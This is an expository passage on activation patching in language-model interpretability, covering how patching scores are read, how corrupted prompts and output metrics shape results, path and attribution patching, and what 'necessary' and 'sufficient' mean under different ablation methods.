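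Scores for different sites need not add up to 100 per cent, so a score of 80 per cent doesn't mean that the site contributes 80 per cent of the effect. The residual stream at layer 10 and at layer 11 can both score close to 100 per cent, because layer 11 passes on nearly everything it received. Separate scores can also add up to less than the score for patching the sites together. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied how Llama 2 7B reconstructs a word from its pieces. Patching one attention head closed 17 per cent of the gap and patching two others together closed 7 per cent, but patching all three closed 39 per cent. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found the same pattern when they patched 3, 5 or 10 neighbouring MLP blocks at once. The highest effect was 1.40 to 1.75 times the sum of the separate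 effects. A score for a window of layers therefore cannot be divided among its layers.

Scores can also fall below 0. If the patched logit difference is −3, the score is −0.2, and the patch has moved the model further towards "Paris". *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, takes a negative score to mean that the component suppresses the right answer. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied a model that switches from English to French when it reads a certain nine-token Latin phrase. They patched clean activations into a run with the phrase corrupted, and the MLP blocks in layers 5 to 30 all scored between −5 and −20 per cent. They attribute these scores instead to a mismatch between the patched activation and the corrupted activations around it, which seems plausible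 when every block in a long stretch is slightly negative. If a component really does suppress the right answer, corrupting it in the clean run should also make that answer more likely, as Heimersheim and Nanda report for some attention heads.

The score can exceed 1. If the patched logit difference is 4, for example, the score is 1.2. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) describes such values as amplification beyond the clean run. This can happen when the patch restores a component that promotes the answer but not one that normally suppresses it, so a site that scores 1.2 doesn't explain the behaviour better than one that scores 1.

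A component that scores near 0 may still contribute, because a head may need other clean information around it before it can make a difference. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, however, takes a score of 0 to mean that the component does not contribute. In a comparison task with numbers, *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) found that copying a single head into the corrupted run had almost no effect. It therefore also restored the residual stream from the previous layer, and used the effect of restoring the stream alone as the baseline.

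The score divides a patch's effect by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so a small gap can inflate it. If the runs differ by only 0.1, a patch that moves the output by 0.3 gets a score of 3 and can dominate an average. *Trust, but Don't Verify* limits this effect by capping extreme values at the 5th and 95th percentiles. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which studies models that read bar charts, leaves its scores uncapped and reports that no example had a gap below one millionth. That rules out division by almost zero, but a gap of 0.01 could still turn a trivial change into a large score.

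A patch can raise the score by damaging the model. Suppose that in the corrupted run "Rome" has a logit of 10 and "Paris" has 12, and that a patch which simply disrupts the model lowers both to 8. The logit difference rises from −2 to 0 and the score is 0.4, even though the logit for "Rome" has fallen and the model has recovered nothing about the Colosseum. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of this because the corrupted run starts with a strong preference for the wrong answer, which almost any damage reduces. They advise checking the two answers separately.

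Papers also differ in what a score of 1 means. In *reward-lens*, it means the patch has completely removed the model's preference, whereas in the formula above it means the patch has completely restored the behaviour.

### What the corrupted prompt leaves out

An activation that is the same in both runs scores exactly 0, however much the model depends on it, because patching it changes nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can find components that respond to which politician the prompt names. It cannot find a component that represents that the answer should be a country, because that component's activation is the same for both prompts.

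The choice of second prompt determines what patching locates. Patching between "The Colosseum is in" and its Italian translation locates where the model represents the language. Patching between a prompt for the Colosseum's city and one for its country locates the activations that determine which of these facts the model recalls.

Busigin and Pinter's study shows how much this choice can matter. They split words that are normally one token into two, such as "po" + "or" and "err" + "or". Some splits leave the model with a good representation of the word and others do not. They copied activations from a successful split into a failed one and measured how close a late activation came to the one for the unsplit source word. For pairs like "poor" and "error", which end in the same piece, patching the second layer's attention output at that last piece closed 53 per cent of the gap. For pairs like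 "folder" and "food", which begin with the same piece, the same patch closed 1 per cent.

In both cases, the attention heads bring information about the first piece to the last one. But "folder" and "food" share the piece "fo", so the patch replaces one vector with a nearly identical one (average cosine 0.95). A researcher who used only such pairs could easily have concluded that attention contributes nothing.

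The standard illustration is a name-completion task: "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. The table, adapted from Heimersheim and Nanda, shows five ways to corrupt the prompt.

| Names in the corrupted prompt | Its answer | What patching traces |
|---|---|---|
| John and Alice … John | Alice | The names themselves |
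| John and Mary … Mary | John | Who receives the milk, by name and by position |
| Mary and John … Mary | John | Who receives the milk, by name only (the recipient comes second in both prompts) |
| John and Mary … Alice | No clear answer | Whether a name appears twice |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | No clear answer | Everything relevant to the task |

Zhang and Nanda tested how the choice of which words to change affects patching results in GPT-2 small, where earlier work had identified three "name mover" heads that copy the answer to the output. They found at most one of these heads when they changed the second "John", but found all three with almost every technique they tried when they changed the first "John" and "Mary". They recommend changing different words and comparing the results.

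Results in recent studies still depend on the choice of corrupted prompt, which "essentially defines the task" (*When Models Decide and When They Bind*, 2026). For multiple-choice science questions, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reorders the options so that the correct letter changes. The two prompts are closely matched, but a component that works out the scientific answer should behave similarly in both and so score low. The experiment therefore mainly tests how the model gets from the answer to its letter.

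The same question arises for moral concepts. Patching activations from "Stealing from a friend is" into "Borrowing from a friend is" might make the model answer "wrong", but the patch could be transferring wrongness, illegality or only the identity of the verb.

### Random noise or a matched prompt

In their 2022 work on tracing facts, Meng and colleagues added random Gaussian noise to the token vectors of a prompt's subject, such as "The Colosseum", which requires no second prompt. They then restored clean activations one site at a time. Zhang and Nanda compared this method with swapping the subject for a similar one. Their noise had three times the standard deviation of the token vectors.

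One study patched MLP blocks in GPT-2 XL at the last token of the subject, using 145 pairs of factual prompts. Corrupting the prompts with noise produced a clear peak in the patching effect around layer 16, 2 to 5 times as high as the peak from swapping words. A researcher who used noise would have had a much stronger case for saying that the model recalls facts in those layers. But in another model, swapping words gave sharper results for some arithmetic tasks.

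Results from the name-completion task suggest why the two methods give different scores. On clean prompts, the name mover heads give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the second name, the heads behaved the same way with the names' roles reversed. When they added noise instead, the heads split their attention between "Mary" (0.26) and "John" (0.21), so the noise had disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information. Restoring the four earlier heads that direct the name movers gave a score of 1.04 with swapped words but only 0.49 with noise.

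Heimersheim and Nanda wrote in 2024 that researchers had not used noise much recently, but some papers still do. *Trust, but Don't Verify*, *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing* and *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) all add noise at three standard deviations, and the last also keeps Meng and colleagues' windows of ten layers. Other recent work uses matched prompts. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) patches between "Rome is the capital of" and "Paris is the capital of", and *Inside VLM Chart Reading* patches between an original and an altered input with different correct answers.

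Kulumba and colleagues tried both kinds of corruption on the Latin phrase. With noise, the model's output degenerated into repeated characters or fragments of code in 6 of 10 test cases. They then replaced the phrase with common English words such as "the" and "of". When they restored the residual stream at the last token, the two corruptions gave results within about 3 percentage points of each other from layer 7 on. At layer 3, recovery was 1 per cent with noise and 47 per cent with ordinary words. They attribute this difference to noise leaving the next few layers with nothing coherent to combine with the restored activation.

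They conclude that the structure of their circuit does not depend on the corruption, including their finding that the signal reaches the last token mainly around layers 4 and 5. This is convincing for the later layers. But if almost half of the effect returns at layer 3 when the corruption uses ordinary words, the last token probably carries useful information earlier than the experiment with noise suggests. A matched prompt seems the better default, and noise is easier to defend when someone has checked it against an alternative, as they did here.

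### Probability or logit difference

The choice of output measure can also change the apparent location. Probabilities depend exponentially on logits, so the same change in logits can change a probability by very different amounts, depending on the starting point. If "Rome" and "Paris" were the only possible answers, raising the logit difference from −6 to −4 would raise the probability of "Rome" from 0.2 to 1.8 per cent, while raising it from −1 to 1 would raise the probability from 27 to 73 per cent. Scores based on the logit difference credit components more consistently, because components add to the residual stream and the logit difference is roughly a projection of that stream. The patch that scored 0.8 above would score 0.91 if these probabilities were used instead.

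Zhang and Nanda compared probability and logit difference as metrics for patching on factual prompts with swapped subjects. With probability, the summed effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times the summed effect at its middle tokens. With logit difference, the ratio was 1.22, so a researcher using probability would have had far more reason to single out the last token.

Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. In the name-completion task, head 10 in layer 11 of GPT-2 small is known to lower the score of "Mary". Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which for a negative effect meant −0.027 or lower. This head's effect was −0.022, so it was missed. After corruption, the probability of "Mary" was only 0.03, so no patch could have lowered it by more than that. Zhang and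 Nanda did detect the head with the logit difference, which has no such lower limit.

Most of the recent studies use logits or log-probabilities. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* uses logits because they vary more smoothly from one patch to the next. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, which matters when the answer is a number with several tokens. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) still uses probability to search for heads that promote the right answer. Probability's floor at zero matters less here than it would in a search for suppressors, but the exponential scale still affects how the heads rank.

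None of these measures is right for every purpose. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most but recommend computing several measures, and they accept accuracy for confirming a finished explanation. Accuracy is too coarse for exploration because only the component that pushes the right answer into first place changes the score.

### Path patching

An ordinary patch affects everything downstream of it, so it cannot show how one component influences another. Path patching changes only what one component receives from another. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a hypothetical model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together and raises the logit of "Prize". Path patching can change what the neuron receives from the head without changing what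 other components receive from it.

Suppose a researcher saves the head's output on "Purple Peace" and patches it into the run on "Nobel Peace". The model no longer answers "Prize", so the head matters, but it could be acting through the neuron or promoting "Prize" by itself, with the neuron only amplifying its signal. To find out which, the researcher gives the "Purple" version of the head's output to the neuron alone, while everything else still receives the "Nobel" version. Because the residual stream is a sum, this only requires subtracting the head's "Nobel" output from the neuron's input and adding its "Purple" output. The model again stops answering "Prize". When the researcher makes the same change only to what the final output step receives directly from the head, the model still answers "Prize", so the head works through the neuron.

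In Zhang and Nanda's experiments, patching whole heads missed several heads that earlier work had found with path patching. They conclude that a full account of the task needs both path patching and manual inspection. Path patching can require many more experiments because it tests connections between heads. GPT-2 small has 144 heads but 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers.

### Testing the position and the vector

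A successful patch shows that inserting a particular vector at a particular place changes the model's answer. It does not show whether the place matters or whether another vector would have had the same effect.

David and Fomin tested both in *Context Is King* (2026). They wrote prompts that declare a new order for the days of the week, such as one that begins with Wednesday and Monday, and then ask which day comes after a given day. They replaced the activation at that day's name with the activation of another day from the same context. If the model uses this activation to identify the day, it should name the day that follows the inserted one in the new order. Gemma-31B did so in all 84 cases, where chance would give about 14 per cent.

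For one control, they inserted a random vector of the same length as the real activation. This produced the predicted answer only at chance level, so the size of the intervention does not explain the result. For the other, they inserted the real activation one token away from the day's name. In roughly the first fifth of the layers, this still changed the answer as predicted. By about 45 per cent of the way through the model, the patch worked only at the name.

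At the early layers, the inserted vector encodes which day it is, and later layers can use that information from a neighbouring token as well. A successful patch at the day's name is therefore not evidence that the name's position is special. David and Fomin suggest that the model has not yet linked the day to its place in the new order. They ran the wrong-position control at only two layers where the patch was effective, so the layer at which this changes is uncertain.

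The control also changes the comparison between models. Gemma-E2B, a much smaller model, followed the inserted day in 90 per cent of cases at its best layer, close to the larger model's result, but it had no deep layer where the patch both worked and passed the wrong-position test. When the prompt kept the normal order of the week, the patch never worked in this model.

Busigin and Pinter also tested whether attention in early layers carries information about the previous token in any text. They repeated their patch on ordinary two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat". The patch closed 6.2 per cent of the gap, compared with 50.8 per cent for split words on the same measure. This supports their claim that the attention output matters especially for rebuilding words. A study that claims to have located a value needs a similar control, using prompts that differ in some ordinary way unrelated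 to the value.

### Attribution patching

Patching every neuron takes a lot of compute because each neuron needs a separate run at each token position. For a model with 16 layers of 8,000 neurons, a five-token prompt requires 640,000 runs. Attribution patching estimates all of the effects at once from gradients, which measure how much the output would change for a tiny change in each activation.

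Let m(a) be the output measure when the activation at a site is a and the rest of the corrupted run responds to it. Patching measures the exact effect, m(a_clean) − m(a_corrupted). If m is close to a straight line between the two values, its slope at the corrupted value gives

m(a_clean) ≈ m(a_corrupted) + (a_clean − a_corrupted) × gradient

and therefore

estimated effect = (a_clean − a_corrupted) × gradient

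For a vector, the researcher multiplies entry by entry and adds the products. One backward pass computes the gradients for all activations, so that pass, a clean run and a corrupted run are enough for every site. Edge attribution patching does the same for paths, multiplying the change in one component's output by the gradient at another component's input. According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), this takes a small fixed number of passes instead of one run per connection. Like ordinary patching, it requires a corrupted prompt that lines up with the clean one.

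The estimate fails when m is nonlinear. For example, m(a) = min(1, a) rises with a until it reaches 1 and then stays flat. If the patch changes a from 0 to 3, the exact effect is 1 − 0 = 1.

| Where the researcher takes the gradient | Gradient | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| At the corrupted value, a = 0 | 1 | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| At the clean value, a = 3 | 0 | 3 × 0 = 0 |
| Averaged along the path from 0 to 3 | 1/3 | 3 × 1/3 = 1 |

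The estimate of 0 comes from saturation. The activation is so far above the level needed that a tiny change makes no difference, although removing it entirely would. Edge attribution patching usually takes its gradients in the clean run, where this can happen. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) points out an extreme case, which arises when the output measure is the KL divergence between the current output distribution and that of the clean run. In the clean run, the divergence is 0, its minimum, so all its gradients are 0 and every component appears irrelevant.

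*Have Faith in Faithfulness* therefore introduced a version that uses integrated gradients, which averages the gradients at several points between the two prompts. In the example, averaging over the whole path gives the exact effect, because adding up the slope along the path gives the total rise. With only five evenly spaced points (0.3, 0.9, 1.5, 2.1 and 2.7), the gradient is 1 at two of them, so the average is 0.4 and the estimate is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2.

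In a real model, even an average over very many points would not be exact. *Beyond Patching* describes the method as blending the token vectors of the two prompts and running the model on each blend. This changes all activations together, whereas a patch changes one and the rest of the corrupted run changes only in response. Following each site's own path would give the right answer, but it would take several runs per site and therefore more compute than patching. *EAP-GP* (2025) keeps the averaging but uses the gradients to adjust the path so that less of it passes through flat regions.

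*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) uses the integrated-gradient version because of saturation. Its formula for the basic method multiplies the gradient by the activation itself instead of by the difference between two activations. This estimates the effect of setting the activation to zero, an arbitrary value that patching was meant to avoid.

These estimates are most useful for choosing which sites to actually patch, especially since different attribution methods can rank the same sites differently. For that purpose, the estimate of 0 is the worse of the two errors in the table. An estimate of 3 for a true effect of 1 wastes at most one patched run, but the researcher will not select a site with an estimate of 0 and may never patch it.

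## What "necessary" and "sufficient" mean in a patching experiment

Papers often conclude from a patching score that a site is "necessary" for a behaviour, "sufficient" for it, or both. In logic, A is necessary for B if B never occurs without A, and sufficient for B if B occurs whenever A does. For example, having four sides is necessary but not sufficient for being a square. Both definitions cover every possible case, whereas a patching experiment tests only a few.

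If noising a site in a clean run makes the behaviour fail, the site was necessary to maintain it in that run. If denoising a site in a corrupted run brings the behaviour back, the site was sufficient to restore it in that run. Neither result implies the other, and both depend on five choices:

- **The prompt pair.** Neither test can find a site whose activation is the same in both runs.
- **The replacement value.** A zero, an average and an activation from another prompt can do different amounts of damage.
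- **The rest of the network.** Noising surrounds the patched site with clean activations, and denoising surrounds it with corrupted ones.
- **The output measure.** The logit difference can halve while the model's top answer stays the same.
- **The threshold.** Someone has to decide how large a change counts as a failure or a recovery.

### AND and OR circuits

Suppose two components, A and B, feed a third, C, and only C affects the output. A and B are both 1 in the clean run and both 0 in the corrupted run. In an AND circuit, C is 1 only if both A and B are 1. In an OR circuit, C is 1 if at least one of them is 1. The table gives the value of C after each patch.

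| Patched site | AND, noising (C starts at 1) | AND, denoising (C starts at 0) | OR, noising (C starts at 1) | OR, denoising (C starts at 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B together | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the AND circuit, A is necessary but not sufficient. Noising it breaks the behaviour, but restoring it doesn't bring the behaviour back while B is still corrupted. In the OR circuit, A is sufficient but not necessary, because B keeps C at 1 when A is noised. A sweep that only noises single sites would therefore miss A and B in an OR circuit, and a sweep that only denoises single sites would miss both in an AND circuit. The example comes from Heimersheim and Nanda, who sometimes write "denoising" when they mean noising in their account of the OR case.

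*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a third type, the ADDER, in which C is the sum of its inputs. Both tests find the inputs of an ADDER, since corrupting either one lowers the sum and restoring either one raises it. The paper proposes running both tests and assigning a connection to an AND gate if only noising finds it, an OR gate if only denoising finds it, and an ADDER if both do. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses the same scheme. The scheme works only if the two tests have comparable thresholds. For example, a connection in an ADDER that carries 50 per cent of the effect would pass a 40 per cent cut-off for noising but miss a 60 per cent cut-off for denoising, so the scheme would mistake the ADDER for an AND gate. Chen and colleagues include a score to detect this misalignment.

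Whether two components look like an AND gate or an OR gate can also depend on the output measure. Suppose two attention heads each add 2 to the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris" when clean and 0 when corrupted, while the rest of the model adds −1. The logit difference is 3 in the clean run and −1 in the corrupted run. Noising one head lowers it from 3 to 1, and restoring one head raises it from −1 to 1. The model answers "Rome" in both cases, so the heads look like an OR gate if we judge by the answer. If the rest of the model adds −3 instead, the clean run gives 1, the corrupted run gives −3, and either patch gives −1, so the same heads look like an AND gate. But measured by the logit difference, each head accounts for half of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs in both examples. Components in a transformer add their outputs to the residual stream, so some of the AND and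 OR gates that researchers report may be sums with a threshold applied.

### The "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit

Whether a site counts as necessary or sufficient also depends on its depth, as the hypothetical "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit shows. In this example, a head passes "Nobel" to a neuron that combines it with "Peace", and the corrupted prompt replaces both words, as in "Purple Window".

Noising identifies every part of the circuit, because the model stops answering "Prize" if a researcher corrupts the token vector of either word, the head's output or the neuron's output. Denoising a single site identifies only the neuron. Restoring the head's output fails because it delivers "Nobel" to the neuron while the other word is still "Window". Restoring the token vector of "Peace" fails because the neuron still doesn't receive "Nobel".

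Restoring the neuron works because its saved activation comes from the clean run, where the neuron received "Nobel" from the head and "Peace" from the token vector. The head's output is still corrupted in the patched run, but this doesn't matter because the circuit needs the head only as an input to the neuron. In general, a restored activation at layer 20 reflects clean versions of everything in the earlier layers that fed it. Late sites therefore have an advantage in denoising experiments, and a high score at layer 20 doesn't show that the model did the relevant computation there.

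Path patching gives a similar result. Restoring two connections, from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron, is enough to recover "Prize" in the corrupted run. Keeping "Prize" in the clean run while noising everything else requires sparing three connections, including the one from the head to the neuron. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the two connections as a cross-section of the circuit and the three as the full circuit.

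Whether a head is sufficient also depends on the prompt pair. If the corrupted prompt is "Purple Peace", the second word is already right, and restoring the head alone brings back "Prize". The same head in the same model is insufficient with the other corrupted prompt.

### From a restored behaviour to a concept

Suppose that restoring one MLP block's activation from the Colosseum prompt at "Louvre" in "The Louvre is in" makes the model answer "Rome". This doesn't establish that the block is sufficient for the concept of the Colosseum, because the block supplied only part of what differed between the prompts, and the corrupted prompt supplied the rest of what the model needed. The restored activation might also carry the city rather than the landmark. If so, it would change the answer to this question but not to a question about the building's age.

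In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) showed a vision-language model the Irish flag and asked it six questions about the country. When they replaced the part of the activations associated with Ireland with the part associated with Tunisia, four answers changed to the Tunisian ones, including the capital (Tunis) and the currency code (TND), but the internet domain and the calling code did not. This is much better evidence for a representation of the country than a change in one answer would be, although the two failures suggest that the patch did not transfer everything the model uses.

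*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from less varied evidence. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which is trained to approximate an activation as a sum of a few vectors, called features, from a large learned set. It selects the features that appear both when a language model predicts an answer and when it writes out its reasoning. Ablating these features disrupted the answer's probability, and patching only them recovered 1.05 times the original probability on average. The paper concludes that the features are necessary and sufficient, and that they capture the reasoning that leads to the answer.

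The first conclusion is reasonable if it concerns the answer's probability under these two interventions. The second doesn't follow, because some of the features could represent the answer itself. They describe the residual stream, which by that point contains the results of all the earlier layers. A written explanation usually mentions the answer, so such features could easily appear in both places.

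The choice of output measure also limits what the experiment can show. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) tests sufficiency by adding features to neutral inputs, and necessity by removing them from inputs that contain a relation. In both tests, it measures how strongly a probe favours that relation over its closest rival. The features could pass both tests even if the model never used them to produce text, and the paper explicitly makes no claim about the model's predictions.

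Similarly, breaking a behaviour by noising a component doesn't show that the component represents a particular concept. The head in the Nobel example copies the previous word, whatever it is. Noising it breaks "Nobel Peace Prize", but would presumably break many other phrases too, so "the Nobel head" would be a bad name for it. A researcher has to check whether the noising also breaks unrelated behaviours before attributing the damage to a particular concept.

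*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's refusal of harmful requests as an example. If changing a site changes how often the model refuses, the experiment supports a claim about that intervention's effect under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that the site is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the result will hold for new prompts designed to get round refusals. Patching also can't separate two properties that always change together in the prompts, such as sentiment and topic.

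### INUS conditions

Many ordinary causes are neither necessary nor sufficient for their effects. The philosopher J. L. Mackie gave the example of a short circuit that starts a house fire. The short circuit is not sufficient, because the fire also needs flammable material nearby, and it is not necessary, because something else, such as an overturned stove, could have started a fire. Mackie called such a cause an INUS condition, which is an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a condition that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient*.

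A component can be neither necessary nor sufficient for a behaviour and still be an essential part of one route to it. Suppose the output is (A AND B) OR D, so that A and B together produce the behaviour, and so does D alone. Noising A in a clean run has no effect because D still works. Restoring A in a corrupted run has no effect because B is still corrupted.

To find A, the researcher also has to change another site. Noising A breaks the behaviour if D is already corrupted, and restoring A brings the behaviour back if B is already clean. But nobody knows in advance which other site to change. A model with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, so an exhaustive search quickly becomes impractical.

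Mackie's definition also describes the sites that pass the denoising test more accurately than the word "sufficient" does. The restored site works together with everything the two prompts share, and the corrupted run shows that the shared part alone is not enough. The experiment therefore shows that the site is a necessary part of a sufficient condition.

### Pearl's probabilities

The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined probabilities of necessity and sufficiency, which replace the yes-or-no verdicts with rates. For a patching experiment, the cause is the clean value of a site and the effect is the behaviour:

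- The **probability of necessity** is the chance, among cases with both the clean value and the behaviour, that the behaviour would have failed with the corrupted value.
- The **probability of sufficiency** is the chance, among cases with neither, that the behaviour would have occurred with the clean value.
- The **probability of necessity and sufficiency** is the chance that the behaviour would occur with the clean value and fail with the corrupted one.

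*Large Language Models are Demonstration Pre-Selectors for Themselves* (2025) adapts the ideas of sufficiency and necessity to choosing examples for a prompt. It adds an example to test the first and removes it to test the second.

A researcher can rerun a model on the same prompt with one activation changed, whereas nobody can observe how a patient who took a drug and recovered would have done without it. The share of clean prompts on which noising breaks the behaviour therefore directly estimates the probability of necessity, and the share of corrupted prompts on which denoising restores it estimates the probability of sufficiency. Both estimates hold only for the kinds of prompts and replacement values in the experiment. An average patching score estimates neither probability, because an average recovery of 50 per cent could mean that every answer recovers halfway or that half of the answers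 recover completely.

Huang and Wang calculate these rates for questions about the capitals of countries whose flags the model sees. For each flag, they also run the model on a plain grey image and keep the cases in which it answers correctly with the flag but not without it. They then exchange the parts of the two runs' activations that lie along directions associated with the country. With the largest set of directions, restoring these parts recovered about 85 per cent of the answers, but only 15 per cent of the cases passed both tests. Huang and Wang suggest that other components may also support the original answers, as in an OR circuit. The chosen directions may also cover only part of the information about the country, so that the rest stayed in the same activations when that part was removed.

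Their joint rate requires both tests to succeed on the same example. This makes it a different and stricter measure than Pearl's third probability, which compares two values of a site against one background. A clean run that noising breaks meets Pearl's condition, and so does a corrupted run that denoising restores. With equal numbers of clean and corrupted runs, Pearl's probability is therefore the average of the necessity and sufficiency rates. The necessity rate must be at least 15 per cent, so Pearl's probability would be at least about 50 per cent. The joint rate seems more useful for locating a concept because of its stricter requirement.

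### Zero, mean, resampled and optimal ablation

A test of necessity has to replace the original activation with another value. Suppose one neuron has the value 2 after a singular subject and 10 after a plural one, and the two kinds of subject are equally common. The later layers use this value to set the probabilities of "is" and "are". The probability of "are" is 2 per cent when the value is 2, 50 per cent when it is 3, 90 per cent when it is 6 and 98 per cent when it is 10, and "is" gets the rest. A value of 0 never occurs in ordinary text, and it disrupts the later layers so much that each verb gets 1 per cent.

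The table reports damage as average loss, where the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the correct verb's probability. Without ablation, the average loss is 0.02.

| Ablation | Replacement value | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 4.61 |
| Resampled (the value from a random prompt) | 2 or 10 | 1.97 |
| Mean | 6 | 1.20 |
| Optimal (the constant with the lowest loss) | 3 | 0.69 |

If a site counts as necessary when ablating it raises the loss by more than 1, this neuron is necessary under the first three ablations but not the fourth. All four remove the neuron's information about the subject. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson call the effect of that removal "deletion" and the additional damage from inserting misleading or abnormal information "spoofing". In the example, a resampled value sometimes makes the model assign a high probability to the wrong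 verb, whereas the optimal value makes it favor neither verb.

Li and Janson introduced optimal ablation, which replaces a component's activation with a constant, to reduce spoofing. They train the constant, starting from the mean activation and adjusting it to bring the ablated model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones. No replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage on average, because its average damage is an average of the damage done by individual constants, and none of them does less than the best constant.

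They compared the methods on all 156 attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, using the name-completion task. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11.1 per cent of the loss from zero ablation, 17.7 per cent of the loss from resampling and 33.0 per cent of the loss from mean ablation. Most of the apparent importance of a typical component under the older methods therefore came from the replacement activations. The methods also ranked the components differently. The ranking from patching with a different-names prompt had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking from optimal ablation, but only 0.59 with the ranking from zero ablation.

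Optimal ablation can also miss components that the model needs. For example, a component that signals that the sentence calls for a name may have nearly the same activation on every prompt in this task. Replacing that activation with a constant would then barely change the model's output, so the component would appear unimportant even if the model could not do the task without it. Zero ablation would reveal this dependence, but the measured effect would also include damage from the abnormal value.

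### Four definitions from 2026

Recent papers define "necessary" and "sufficient" in ways that can lead to different conclusions about the same site. Besides Huang and Wang's rates and the definition in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, two other definitions appear in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) and *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026).

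| Work | Test of necessity | Test of sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* | Accuracy falls more after zeroing the circuit than after zeroing a random set of the same size | The circuit alone reproduces the behaviour (a definition in words, without a formula) |
| Yao and colleagues | Mean ablation shrinks the preference for the right verb | An activation from the opposite sentence shifts the preference towards the other verb |
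| Shilov and colleagues | Zeroing the neurons changes the output by a KL divergence of at least 0.7 | Zeroing the other MLP neurons in the same layers changes it by at most 0.2 |
| Huang and Wang | Activations from the grey image make a right answer wrong | Activations from the flag make a wrong answer right |

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* defines necessity as

(accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / original accuracy

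If the original accuracy is 90 per cent, and it falls to 80 per cent without the random set and 35 per cent without the circuit, necessity is (80 − 35) / 90 = 0.5. The random set has to contain the same mix of heads and MLP blocks as the circuit, which is difficult when the circuit includes most of the model's MLP blocks. One of the paper's two attribution methods produces circuits for the Gemma 2 models made almost entirely of MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks among its 234 components, so a circuit with about a tenth of the components leaves only a few MLP blocks for the control.

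Yao and colleagues use pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". They define the agreement gap as the log-probability of "is" minus that of "are". Suppose the gap is 3 for the first sentence and −3 for the second. If mean ablation of some neurons reduces the first sentence's gap from 3 to 0.6, the neurons' necessity is (3 − 0.6) / 3 = 0.8. If patching in the same neurons' activations from the second sentence moves the gap from 3 to −1.5, their sufficiency is (3 − (−1.5)) / (3 − (−3)) = 0.75.

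Yao and colleagues measure the circuit's size by finding the smallest set of top-ranked neurons that scores at least 50 per cent on both necessity and sufficiency. In this example, a patch that reduces the gap to 0 has a sufficiency of exactly 50 per cent. The model then has no preference between the verbs, so a set can count as sufficient without making the model switch to "are". This threshold is workable for comparing circuit sizes during training, but it is a weak standard for sufficiency.

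Shilov and colleagues test whether candidate neurons are sufficient by removing the other MLP neurons in the tested layers and measuring the KL divergence from the original output. If the model doesn't need the MLP blocks in those layers, any neurons would appear sufficient, because removing the others changes nothing. They therefore also require a KL divergence of at least 0.7 when the candidates are removed too. In all these tests, they leave in place a few "always on" neurons that matter for a large share of prompts.

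One group has six neurons that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". Removing these six gave a median divergence of 4.99, while keeping only them and four always-on neurons, out of 86,016 in the six layers, gave 0.053. Removing everything but the four gave 3.15, which is less than removing the six alone. Without the six, the remaining neurons may push the model towards wrong answers, so the 4.99 probably includes more than the loss of the group's own contribution.

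This test also leaves the attention heads and the other layers untouched, so "sufficient" means something different here than in a denoising experiment. Suppose a behaviour requires both a neuron and an attention head. The neuron can be sufficient under Shilov and colleagues' definition because the head is still working, but it is insufficient in a denoising experiment because the head is still corrupted.

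Huang and Wang's rates are easy to interpret, but they measure only whether the answer is right. An intervention therefore counts as evidence of necessity whether it makes the model name another capital or produce nonsense.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Researchers who claim to have found a whole circuit usually judge it by other criteria, such as faithfulness, which means that the circuit can perform the task in isolation. To test this, they run the clean prompt, corrupt everything outside the circuit, and compare the output with the full model's. This differs from pasting saved clean activations into a corrupted run because the circuit has to compute its own activations. In the Nobel example, restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize". But a circuit that contains only the neuron is not faithful, because the head outside it is corrupted and no longer delivers "Nobel"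 to the neuron.

A circuit is complete if it includes everything the model uses for the task. According to Chen and colleagues, Wang and colleagues introduced this criterion and required that the circuit and the full model behave alike when any subset of the circuit's components is removed from both. There are too many subsets to test them all, so later papers often remove the whole circuit from the model and check that performance collapses.

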